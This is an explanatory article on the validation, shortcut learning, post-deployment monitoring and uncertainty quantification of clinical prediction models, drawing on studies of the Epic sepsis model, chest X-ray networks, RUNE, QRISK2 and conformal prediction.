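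Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. In the 2021 validation, the model had an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Of the flagged stays, 843 involved sepsis, about one in eight. Doctors had given most of those patients timely antibiotics anyway. Only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 flagged stays.

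Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the gap came largely from how the developers defined sepsis and its onset. They identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by recognising patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the official American ones and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

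Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior researcher, didn't accuse the company of an analytical mistake and attributed the difference in results to the definition of sepsis. But only one of the two definitions can be used to test whether an alert would tell a doctor something she didn't already know.

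Several later validations also found poor performance, including one in two county emergency departments (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). This makes it less likely that the Michigan result was specific to that single academic centre. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A good warning would be especially useful in these hospitals.

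Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, with a new label and with training on each hospital's own patients, as Dutta and colleagues describe. In a 2026 study, Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems. The first version had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second did better at every site. The second version's AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 even when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. The first version had failed this test, so the revision appears to have fixed a real fault.

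The new version has weaknesses that its headline AUC doesn't show. Without a blood count, it gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* objects that many validations judge a constantly updating model by a single figure per patient, such as the highest score. In the 2026 data, a hospital that treated every high score as a separate alert would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

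More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's fingerprint

External validation can show that a model fails elsewhere without showing why. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) built networks to test a particular explanation for such failures. Their 158,323 chest X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked 34% of the Mount Sinai images as pneumonia, but about 1% of the others.

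A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two sites combined and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also looked better on the combined images than on those from either site alone, where its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

This can happen because the AUC compares patients in pairs, one with pneumonia and one without. In roughly three-quarters of such pairs in the combined images, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from NIH. A model can get all those pairs right by recognising the hospital. When the researchers ranked patients only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital, they got an AUC of 0.861.

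Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The researchers then created training sets in which only the distribution of pneumonia between the two sites differed. Each had 10,000 patients per site and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%:

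| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUC, same two sites | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both sites | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, knowing which hospital an image came from didn't help predict it, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on images from the training hospitals. When the rates were very unequal, its performance improved on images from the training hospitals but got worse in Indiana. This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original drop in performance, which could also have come from differences in patients or labels. For instance, the Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

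Even a model trained and tested at a single hospital can use where an image was taken to predict disease. One network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

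These were research networks, not products, but in 2026 Huang and colleagues found the same kind of problem, the beam-direction shortcut, in a much newer model.

### COVID-19 and the limits of external validation

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined what such networks learn by training their own in the same way, with COVID-19 images from one source and images without it from another. The positive images were 408 X-rays collected largely from figures in scientific papers, and the negative ones were the NIH collection. Any consistent difference between the two sources, medical or not, therefore predicted the label.

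The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images, which all came from one region, also did poorly on outside data.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations before attributing the drop in performance to shortcuts. The networks might have been too complex, but simpler models showed the same drop. Many Spanish patients might also have tested positive without visible lung disease, and no X-ray model could detect those cases. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

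Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also marked the left-right markers and the edges of the image. A highlighted marker doesn't prove that a network uses it, so the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the negative X-ray and fell for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, apparently because patients had been positioned differently in the two data sources.

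The study also found a weakness in external validation. The difference in positioning was present in both the American and the Spanish data, so a network that relied on it could keep some of its accuracy at the new hospitals. A model that passes an external test may therefore still be using a shortcut that works at both sites. Researchers can expose such a shortcut by changing the feature directly, but only if they already suspect that feature.

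*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review that, a year into the pandemic, found few clinically usable models of this kind, partly because of shortcuts. The pipeline is free software that checks collections of X-rays for such problems before anyone trains a model on them.

### What clinicians add

Data can show that a feature matters to a model, but judging whether it should matter often requires clinical knowledge. Clinicians can read through an interpretable model's terms and identify the implausible ones, as they did with asthma.

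Clinicians can critique an opaque image model by labelling what changes in counterfactual images. DeGrave and colleagues used a second network to alter X-rays until they resembled the opposite class. To make an X-ray look positive for COVID-19, this network made the lungs whiter, which matches how the disease looks, but it also added or removed text and markers and changed the edges of the image. Recognising that a model shouldn't rely on a printed letter takes no medical training. More knowledge is needed to judge its use of the outline of the heart or the diaphragm, which the COVID-19 classifiers also relied on, although radiologists don't routinely look there for the disease. The researchers interpreted the images themselves, so the study doesn't show how consistently practising clinicians would label them.

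Other staff may know things that doctors don't. A technician at Mount Sinai could probably have told the researchers that the emergency department used different machines.

Clinicians can also try to correct which parts of an image a network relies on. *MEDebiaser* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that shows a doctor Grad-CAM heatmaps, starting with the images the network is most likely to have got wrong. The doctor outlines the region the network should have used. The software then retrains the network to reduce both diagnostic errors and mismatches between the heatmap and the doctor's outline.

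In a test on public chest X-rays, doctors outlined findings on 100 images, chosen for a rare condition in which the lining of the lung thickens. The results on the test images were:

| Version of the network | AUC | Share of cases found | Share of positive results that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.613 | 31% | 13% |
| Retrained on the 100 images without the outlines | 0.613 | 32% | 14% |
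| Retrained on the 100 images with the outlines | 0.675 | 38% | 16% |

The second row is a good control because it shows that the outlines, not just the extra training, made the difference. The corrected network still missed most cases, and five in six of its positive results were wrong. The test set had only about 1,100 images and the comparison covers one rare finding, so the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

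Shi and colleagues also had six ear, nose and throat doctors, each paired with an engineer, use the system on images from inside the ear. The doctors found it easy to use and rated its effect on bias at more than 5 out of 7. The engineers gave slightly lower ratings, and two remarked that the performance figures had barely changed. A study this small, with about an hour per participant, is evidence that doctors can use such a tool, but not that their corrections make a model safer.

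A better heatmap isn't good evidence either, since the software trains the network to produce heatmaps that match the doctors' outlines. A network could learn to do that while still relying partly on something else.

### When the expert is wrong

An expert can also remove a relation from a model that is surprising but true. In the 1970s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. If a model had linked ulcers to bacterial infection, a careful specialist might well have deleted that relation. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren later showed that bacteria cause many ulcers.

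The invented subgroup example shows the harm such a mistake could do. Suppose the 200 patients in the smaller group all take the same common drug, and the original model correctly predicted 30 deaths among them. A doctor sees no reason why the drug should matter, so the developers delete its term and refit the model. The refitted model predicts 12 deaths in that group and 88 in the other. The total is still 100, and the model looks more sensible than the original.

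People interviewed before MEDebiaser was built worried about this kind of error. One engineer recalled a project in which a model had learned incorrect information from doctors who used it improperly. A surgeon said he preferred to check the results with engineers because he might make mistakes without realising.

Developers can treat an expert's edit as a hypothesis and test it in the same way as the model:

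1. Write down why the feature seems wrong and what should happen if the expert is right. If a marker is a shortcut, for example, removing it should do no harm at a hospital that uses different markers.
2. Keep both versions of the model, and change neither during the test.
3. Run both on patients that nobody used to train the model or choose the edit.
4. Compare calibration and discrimination, both overall and in the patients the edit affects, and count how many treatment decisions would change.
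5. Decide in advance what result would lead to restoring the feature.

In MEDebiaser, doctors check the model's results on the test images after each round of corrections and decide whether to continue. This feedback is useful, but after several rounds the doctors have partly fitted the model to those images, so a final test needs new images.

New data can't always show whether an edit to the model was right. For example, while patients with asthma still go straight to intensive care, the unedited model will continue to fit new records better. The test has to include patients for whom the suspected explanation doesn't apply, such as those at a hospital with a different admission policy. If there are no such patients, the decision depends on clinical judgement, and the developers should record that.

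### Monitoring after deployment

A hospital should first test a new model on its own patients, ideally by running it silently on live data. Past records can't show whether every input will be available when a doctor needs the prediction. The editorial *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* (2026) points out that external validation still relies on past data, and that most of the studies it introduces never reached silent testing or a prospective trial.

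A model that passes evaluation can go out of date as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Researchers call this drift. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022) describes a model that predicted whether patients in hospital with COVID-19 would survive 28 days. Levy, Coppa and colleagues trained it at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, then tested it on 25,677 later patients. Survival had risen from 77% in the earlier patients to 89% in the later ones.

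The model's AUC fell only slightly, from 0.772 in its first validation to 0.758. But its average calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and actual survival, grew from about 5 percentage points to 12. The model still ranked patients almost as well as before, but its survival predictions were far too low.

To correct this, Levy and colleagues checked calibration in the latest 2,000 patients, moved forward by 500 patients at a time, and updated the model whenever the error exceeded 3 points. Their preferred update leaves the model's inputs and weights alone and adjusts its output:

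new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The software estimates a and b from recent patients. Changing a shifts all the predictions up or down, and changing b spreads them out or pulls them together. As a rough illustration, a rise in survival from 77% to 89% corresponds to an a of about 0.9 with b left at 1, so a patient with a predicted survival of 50% would now get 71%. Updating both values reduced the average error to 1.6 points, while updating only a reduced it to 2.1, so most of the drift was a simple shift.

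Such an update works well when a model has become wrong in the same way for everyone. It wouldn't fix the invented model with two groups, because that model's total is already right. For the same reason, monitoring the total would never reveal the problem.

The trigger for action also needs to be chosen carefully. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical models, includes an example plan in which the model is reviewed every three months and validated again if the AUC falls below 0.72 or the outcome's frequency changes by more than 10%. At Northwell, the AUC rule would have missed the drift completely, but the frequency rule would have caught it.

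Monitoring gets harder once clinicians act on the predictions, because their actions change the outcomes used to judge the model. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls these actions confounding medical interventions. In an invented example, 40 of 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without help, and prompt treatment prevents this in 20 of them. Only 20 of the 100 alerts then appear correct in the records. An automatic update would lower the predicted risks, the alerts would stop, and patients like the 20 who were helped would no longer get prompt treatment.

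The bias can also run the other way. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert itself can make a patient more likely to meet that definition. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their 2026 study, in which the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the new version arrived. This makes a large effect less likely but doesn't rule it out.

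Statisticians have long had methods for checking each prediction once its outcome is known. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposed using them in medicine in 2021, noting that research on clinical prediction models had yet to adopt them. Monitoring still seems uncommon in practice. A study cited in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* found that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models came with a plan for monitoring after deployment. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, claims that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated and that hospitals rarely have funding to do so.

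### Getting an objection to someone who can act

Clinicians often notice a problem with a model before it shows up in the statistics, but they may have nowhere to report it. One surgeon told Shi and colleagues that she usually received only a model's results and had no way to fix the errors she spotted, which damaged her trust in it.

An objection is most useful if it records the patient, the time, the prediction and the information the clinician thinks the model missed or misused. It then has to reach someone with the authority to correct a faulty input, change the alert threshold, stop using the model for some patients or switch it off. With a commercial model, the hospital may be unable to change the weights itself, so it also needs a contact at the company who can. After the 2021 sepsis study, Singh argued for more open-source models, which outsiders can easily test.

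One objection is weak evidence against a model, but several similar ones suggest a subgroup of patients to check. Suppose nurses keep dismissing sepsis alerts for patients who have just had surgery, because a fast heart rate is common after surgery. The monitoring team reviews all 200 such alerts from the past year and finds that 6 (3%) were for patients with sepsis, compared with 15% of other alerts. The team now has grounds to adjust the model for these patients and can test the change on the next few hundred.

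Objections of this kind will mostly concern false alarms, because nurses can only dismiss alerts they receive. The team therefore also has to search the records for patients who became ill without an alert. There were 1,709 such patients in the Michigan data from 2018 and 2019.

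## How should uncertainty pass from the data into a patient's prediction?

Even a model that has passed every test gives each patient a single number, such as a 14% risk of death. That number may depend on a blood test nobody has done yet, or on only 30 similar patients in the training data, but the screen doesn't show this. Uncertainty propagation carries the effect of such gaps through to the prediction, so the clinician can see how much the estimated risk might change.

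### Where the uncertainty comes from

A prediction for one patient can be uncertain for several reasons:

| Source | Example | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the outcome | Two patients have identical records, and only one dies | Only a new input that tells them apart |
| Limited training data | Very few training patients resembled this one | More training patients |
| Choice of model | Two reasonable models give the same patient 9% and 14% | Evidence about which model suits the task |
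| Missing or mismeasured inputs | Nobody has measured the patient's lactate | Doing the test, or repeating it |
| An error in an earlier step | Software outlines a tumour too generously on a scan, or misreads a doctor's note | Checking the output of that step |

*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) also includes dataset shift, because a new patient may come from a different population than the training patients.

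Statisticians call chance in the outcome "aleatoric uncertainty". They group the other sources as "epistemic uncertainty", or lack of knowledge. More or better information can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

*Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* (2026) has examples of uncertainty that more data can and can't reduce. Its model uses blood markers to estimate the probability that a person is sensitised to allergens. For people with a middling level of the antibody IgE and a normal count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, the probability is 44%. Studying more of them would make the 44% more precise but wouldn't move it towards 0% or 100%, because some people with these results are sensitised and others aren't. For people with low IgE and a very high eosinophil count, the estimate comes from only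 36 participants, so more data would make it more reliable.

Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on the model's inputs. A skin test would distinguish between many of the people with a predicted risk of 44%, so part of what looks like chance comes from a missing input. For the same reason, Barreñada and colleagues argue that a person has no single true risk. Every patient belongs to many groups, such as smokers, 60-year-olds and 60-year-old smokers, and each group has its own risk.

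### Passing an uncertain input through the model

The basic method of propagation works with almost any model:

1. Replace each uncertain input with a distribution, meaning the values it could have and how probable each one is.
2. Draw one value from each distribution.
3. Run the model on those values and record the risk.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 perhaps 1,000 times.
5. Report the average risk and the spread.

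In an invented example, a model predicts death from lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen:

log-odds of death = -3 + 0.5 × lactate

Nobody has measured this patient's lactate. Records of similar patients suggest the following:

| Lactate | Probability | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 38% |

A common shortcut is to fill in the average lactate, here 2.4, which gives a predicted risk of 14%. Propagation instead averages the three risks, weighted by their probabilities, and gives 17%. The two answers differ because risk rises more steeply at higher lactate over this range, so a high value adds more risk than a low value takes away. Random draws are unnecessary here because there are only three possible values.

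Suppose the hospital treats patients whose risk is 20% or more. The patient would go untreated whether her predicted risk was 14% or 17%. But one in five patients like her has a lactate of 5 and a risk of 38%. The doctor can't tell this from a screen that shows only "14%". Showing the three possible risks would let the doctor see that a quick blood test might change the treatment decision.

If the doctor has to decide without the test, she should use the 17% estimate, because about 17 in 100 such patients will die. If the threshold for treatment is 15%, the shortcut would lead her to withhold treatment even though the correct average is above the threshold.

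### Dividing up the variance

The law of total variance separates the uncertainty due to the missing test from the uncertainty that would remain after it:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | L)] + Var(E[Y | L])

Y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if she survives, and L is her lactate. Var means variance, a measure of spread, and E means the average. The term E[Var(Y | L)] is the uncertainty about her survival that would remain on average if the doctor knew her lactate. The term Var(E[Y | L]) is the spread of the three possible risks around their average of 17%, and it exists only because her lactate is unknown.

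In this example, measuring lactate would remove only 0.013 of the total variance of 0.140, or about 9%, and leave 0.127, because even a patient with a 38% risk will probably survive. Yet whether one patient in five gets treated depends on the lactate result. A small share of the variance can matter a great deal if it comes from risks on both sides of a treatment threshold.

### Several uncertain quantities at once

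The model's weights are uncertain too, because developers estimate them from a limited number of patients. Suppose the weight for lactate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, while the -3 stays fixed for simplicity. Three lactate values and two weights give six possible risks, from 7% to 50%. The average risk is still 17%, but the probability that her risk exceeds 20% rises from 20% to 35%. The blood test may no longer show whether her risk exceeds 20%, because a lactate of 3 now means a risk of either 14% or 23%.

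If several inputs are missing, the draws have to preserve the correlations between them. Very ill patients often have both high lactate and low albumin, a blood protein. Software that drew the two independently would too rarely draw both danger signs together, and the spread of predicted risks would usually be too narrow.

We can handle errors from earlier processing steps in the same way. In another invented example, a program reads doctors' notes to identify patients with cancer. When it reports cancer, it is right 80% of the time. Its mistakes include reading "mother had cancer" as the patient's own history. The risk model gives 30% with cancer and 10% without. If the program passes on only "cancer: yes", the screen shows 30%. Propagating the uncertainty gives a weighted average of 26% and shows both possible risks, and a doctor can read the note to check whether the patient has cancer.

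Software can draw several plausible outlines of a tumour on a scan, calculate a volume from each and run the risk model on every volume. The outlines should differ about as much as those drawn by different radiologists. If the software keeps only its best outline, the risk model treats the volume as exact.

### Missing blood tests before emergency surgery

Lactate and albumin are often missing when surgeons need a prediction. In *Highlighting uncertainty in clinical risk prediction*, Mathiszig-Lee, Catling and colleagues (2022) built a model called RUNE for emergency laparotomy, an urgent operation to open the abdomen, often for a blocked bowel or an infection. They used records of 127,134 operations in England and Wales, after which about 11% of patients died in hospital within 60 days. Lactate was missing from 36% of the records and albumin from 59%.

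RUNE is an additive model. If a new patient has no lactate or albumin result, separate models estimate the distribution of plausible values from the patient's other data. The software draws from these distributions to create many complete versions of the record (multiple imputation), then runs RUNE on each version with five draws of RUNE's weights. In the study, this produced 420 predicted risks for each patient, which the software can show as a curve.

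On hospitals held out from training, RUNE had an AUC of 0.867, compared with 0.851 for the standard British calculator refitted to the same data. Its average calibration error was also lower, at 4.2 percentage points compared with 6.6. These figures measure the accuracy of the risks but not whether the spread was the right width.

For a typical patient, the middle 95% of the predicted risks spanned 1.6 percentage points with both test results and 2.9 points with both missing. The difference was much larger for the patients with the least certain predictions. One patient in 40 had a span of more than 12.9 points with both results, and more than 32.3 points with neither.

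Mathiszig-Lee and colleagues use an imaginary 81-year-old man with a blocked bowel to illustrate the benefit. The standard calculator gives him a 4.4% risk of death, just below the 5% at which British guidance calls a patient high-risk. RUNE gives a wide range that extends to higher risks. When his albumin and lactate turn out to be abnormal, RUNE's range narrows around a higher risk, which could have prompted the team to plan intensive care. The researchers chose the patient's results, so the case shows how the display could help but not how often it would.

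RUNE's spread also leaves out risk factors that hospitals never record and the possibility that a different model would be better. It doesn't cover patients whom surgeons considered but did not operate on, because the audit that supplied the data recorded only operations.

### Is a single filled-in value good enough?

Mühlemann, Stange and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing imputation approaches to handle systematically missing inputs in risk calculators*, tested the choice with SCORE2, a European calculator of ten-year cardiovascular risk. They hid the blood pressure and two cholesterol results of 359 women, then tried to predict the result SCORE2 would have given with them. They scored each method by comparing its whole predicted distribution with the right answer, with lower scores being better. Filling in averages scored 0.547, while the two methods that kept the full distribution scored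 0.346 and 0.352. Those two methods were also better at identifying women whose risk was above 5%.

One of the paper's invented patients, a 60-year-old smoker, has a SCORE2 risk of 11.2% with complete data. Filling in average values gives 8.2%, largely because her blood pressure is 150 and the average is 124. The full distributions include 11.2%, but only among their more extreme values. Propagation therefore allows for the possibility that she is unusual, but the doctor can't tell from it that she is. The study also used the calculator's own output as the right answer, so it doesn't show which method best predicts heart attacks and strokes.

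Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, prefer to replace each missing value with a single estimate in models used in practice. They predict the value from the patient's other data, which is better than using the overall average. This is quick and doesn't require access to the training records. Standard multiple imputation adds the new patient to those records and refits everything, which is slow and requires storing the data securely. Mi and colleagues also cite simulations in which the two approaches had similar discrimination, accuracy and calibration.

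RUNE avoids the practical problem because it uses imputation models that its developers have already fitted. They had to leave death out of those models because nobody knows a new patient's outcome. Mi and colleagues warn that random imputation gives biased results unless it includes the outcome. For example, if developers fill in lactate without regard to who died, the fitted link between lactate and death will tend to be too weak. Mathiszig-Lee and colleagues recognised this and tested how sensitive their lactate and albumin curves were to the omission.

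The dispute arises partly from different purposes. A single good value may be enough to rank patients or estimate their average risk, but a doctor can't use it to identify which patients need a blood test before she decides.

### Ensembles and Bayesian models

Developers can use the bootstrap to find out how much a prediction depends on the particular patients in the training data. They draw a new sample of the same size from the training patients, with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. Then they rebuild the model from scratch on the new sample. Repeating this perhaps 1,000 times gives 1,000 predictions for the same patient, and the range containing the middle 95% of them is an uncertainty interval.

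In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) used the bootstrap on two models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. One was trained on 40,830 patients and the other on 500 of them. For one patient, the smaller model predicted a risk of 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. The doctor would have learned little from this interval except that the model was trained on too few patients like this one.

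An ensemble is a group of models that all make a prediction for the same patient. The models can be trained on different bootstrap samples or, for neural networks, from different random starting weights. The average of their predictions is the ensemble's prediction, and how much they differ is a measure of uncertainty. With a Bayesian model, developers instead draw many sets of parameter values from the posterior distribution and calculate the patient's risk with each set. Exact Bayesian calculations are impractical for large neural networks, so developers use approximations or ensembles.

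These methods reveal only the kinds of uncertainty that developers build into them. If every member of an ensemble is a logistic regression with the same inputs, their agreement doesn't show what a different kind of model would predict.

### One patient, many reasonable models

Barreñada and colleagues varied far more than the training sample. They built models that estimate whether an ovarian tumour is cancerous, using 33 ways of fitting the model, 6 ways of defining or filling in the data, and patients from 3 hospitals. They trained each of the 594 combinations on 100 random samples and applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 patients. The table shows how widely the risks for one patient varied, using the average width of the middle 95%:

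| Training patients per model | Only the sample varies | Everything varies |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 46 points |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 41 points |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 39 points |

More data almost eliminated the uncertainty from sampling but barely affected the rest. With a threshold of 10% for recommending surgery, an average of 11% of the models trained on 10,000 patients disagreed with the majority about whether to recommend it for a given patient. The usual measure of performance, AUC, did not reflect this disagreement, since its average was 0.92 or 0.93 in every case.

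The 39 points probably overstate the disagreement among models a hospital would consider, because some of the 59,400 were badly calibrated. But every model used the same six inputs, so the comparison leaves out the choice of inputs, one of the main choices developers make. The larger training sets also consisted of artificial patients generated from real records.

The choice of inputs can have a large effect on a patient's prediction. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) used the records of about 3.9 million English patients to rebuild QRISK2, the cardiovascular model used by British family doctors. They added further illnesses and drugs, the calendar year and the patient's region as inputs. In the final version, they also replaced the average values that QRISK2 fills in for missing test results with plausible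 values drawn at random.

Women with a risk of 9% to 10% in the first model had an average confidence interval of 9.1% to 9.9%, which looks precise. In the final version, the middle 95% of these women had risks from 4.4% to 16.3%, and the range for men was 4.6% to 15.8%. Yet the models' discrimination hardly changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 in women on a measure similar to the AUC.

English doctors consider prescribing cholesterol-lowering statins when a patient's risk reaches 10%. Pate and colleagues estimate that about 6.7 million people in England were above this threshold under the first model, and that 3.8 million of them would fall below it under the final version.

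The largest cause of the variation was the calendar year. Cardiovascular disease had been falling by about 4% a year, and a model that ignores the trend overestimates today's risk. This part of the variation is an error that developers can correct, so showing it to a patient as unavoidable uncertainty would be misleading. Differences in the choice of other inputs are harder to resolve, and the records contained nothing on diet or exercise.

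The choice of model can change a patient's prediction even when the inputs are the same. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five kinds of model to the same six inputs from 6,087 patients with a suspected clot in a leg vein. The models had AUCs from 0.81 to 0.84, but they gave one patient probabilities of 0%, 1.1%, 1.2%, 2.8% and 10%. Doctors generally investigate further above 2%, so the choice of model would have determined whether this patient had more tests.

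Some of this disagreement came from two poorly calibrated models, a random forest that predicted 0% and a support vector machine (another machine learning method) that predicted 10%. A hospital should reject such models instead of treating their predictions as equally plausible. But the other three models had the same AUC and were fairly well calibrated, and their predictions still fell on both sides of the threshold.

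Barreñada and colleagues still think prediction models are useful despite such results. A hospital that follows a good model can do better for its patients overall, even if another equally good model would have led it to treat some of them differently. They conclude that a model should inform a decision about an individual but not determine it.

### Should clinicians and patients see the interval?

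Riley and colleagues argue that every clinical prediction model should indicate how uncertain its predictions are. An uncertainty interval helps regulators and hospitals recognise a model built on too little data, and it can also reveal groups for whom the model works poorly. Riley and colleagues cite a Bayesian model for patients starting chemotherapy whose predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for others.

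Patients who were consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. A member of a group for people with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant's estimate of a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable it could have been. This person thought that telling patients about the uncertainty was "ethically mandatory", but accepted that some would rather not know.

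Opponents reply that a predicted risk already expresses uncertainty. A 30% risk of death means that nobody knows whether this patient will be one of the 30 in 100 who die, and adding "somewhere between 20% and 42%" may only confuse her. An international group that sets standards for patients' decision aids also advises caution about presenting this uncertainty, because it can be distressing and hard to understand. Riley and colleagues accept much of this and don't recommend showing intervals to every patient by default.

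The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If a doctor and patient have to choose without learning anything more, the average risk is enough. The interval becomes useful when they can do another test, ask a specialist or wait. It should therefore matter more to a doctor deciding whether to order a lactate test than to a patient with one treatment option.

Accounting for uncertainty can change even the average prediction. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The usual calculation gives 5.1%, but averaging over the uncertainty in the model gives 4.7%, so he would decline the biopsy. The example is correct, but the change matters little because a man whose risk is so close to his own threshold has little to lose from either choice.

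Whether an interval is too wide depends on the decision. In *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* (2026), a child with a predicted risk of 20% had a bootstrap range of 10% to 30%. The threshold for high risk was 8%, so the child counted as high-risk throughout the range. Similarly, *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (2025) notes that even an interval of 30% to 95% may not matter if every risk in it would lead to the same treatment.

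Patients can also respond differently to the same interval. Riley and colleagues imagine two men, each with an estimated 0.5% risk of prostate cancer and an interval from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might reasonably decide against a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might want more tests because his risk could be as high as 10%.

A displayed interval can also be far too narrow. Most intervals include only the uncertainty from limited training data, as does the 9.1% to 9.9% range that Pate and colleagues calculated. Riley and colleagues add that an interval is unhelpful if the model is poorly calibrated. In one breast cancer model, patients with a predicted 20% risk of recurrence had an actual risk between about 25% and 45%. A doctor may trust a prediction more when it comes with a narrow interval than when it has none, so the screen should list the sources of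 uncertainty the interval includes.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of an interval around a risk. The most common version, split conformal prediction, can be added to any trained model that gives each label a probability:

1. Set aside some labelled cases that the model did not train on. These are the calibration set.
2. For each calibration case, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. A high score means the model did badly.
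3. Choose an acceptable error rate, α, such as 0.1 for 90% coverage. Coverage is the share of cases whose set contains the correct label.
4. Sort the m calibration scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (m + 1) × (1 - α), rounded up. This is the cut-off.
5. For a new patient, include every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

In an invented example with 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. A patient whose probabilities are 70% for pneumonia, 20% for heart failure and 10% for a clot in the lung gets the set "pneumonia or heart failure". Another patient with a 95% probability of pneumonia gets "pneumonia" alone.

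The method comes with a mathematical guarantee:

P(correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 - α

The guarantee holds no matter how bad the model is, but a bad model needs larger prediction sets to meet it. New patients must come from the same population as the calibration cases, so the guarantee can fail when a hospital's patients change or when another hospital adopts the model.

### How many calibration cases are enough?

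The guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, which is attractive in medicine because labelled cases are scarce. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that this guarantee is easy to misread. The promised 90% is an average over many possible calibration sets, as if the hospital repeatedly recalibrated with fresh cases. In practice, a hospital usually calibrates once and uses the same cut-off for thousands of patients.

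A test of this used images of colon tissue that a model sorted into nine types. With a target of 90% and only 10 calibration cases, 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%, although the average over all sets was still above 90%, as expected from the theory. With 200 cases, the shortfall disappeared.

A short calculation explains the 19%. With 10 cases, the cut-off is the highest of the 10 scores. Coverage falls below 85% if all 10 cases come from the 85% that are easiest for the model to predict. The chance of this is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. With 200 cases, a similar calculation gives a chance between 1% and 2%.

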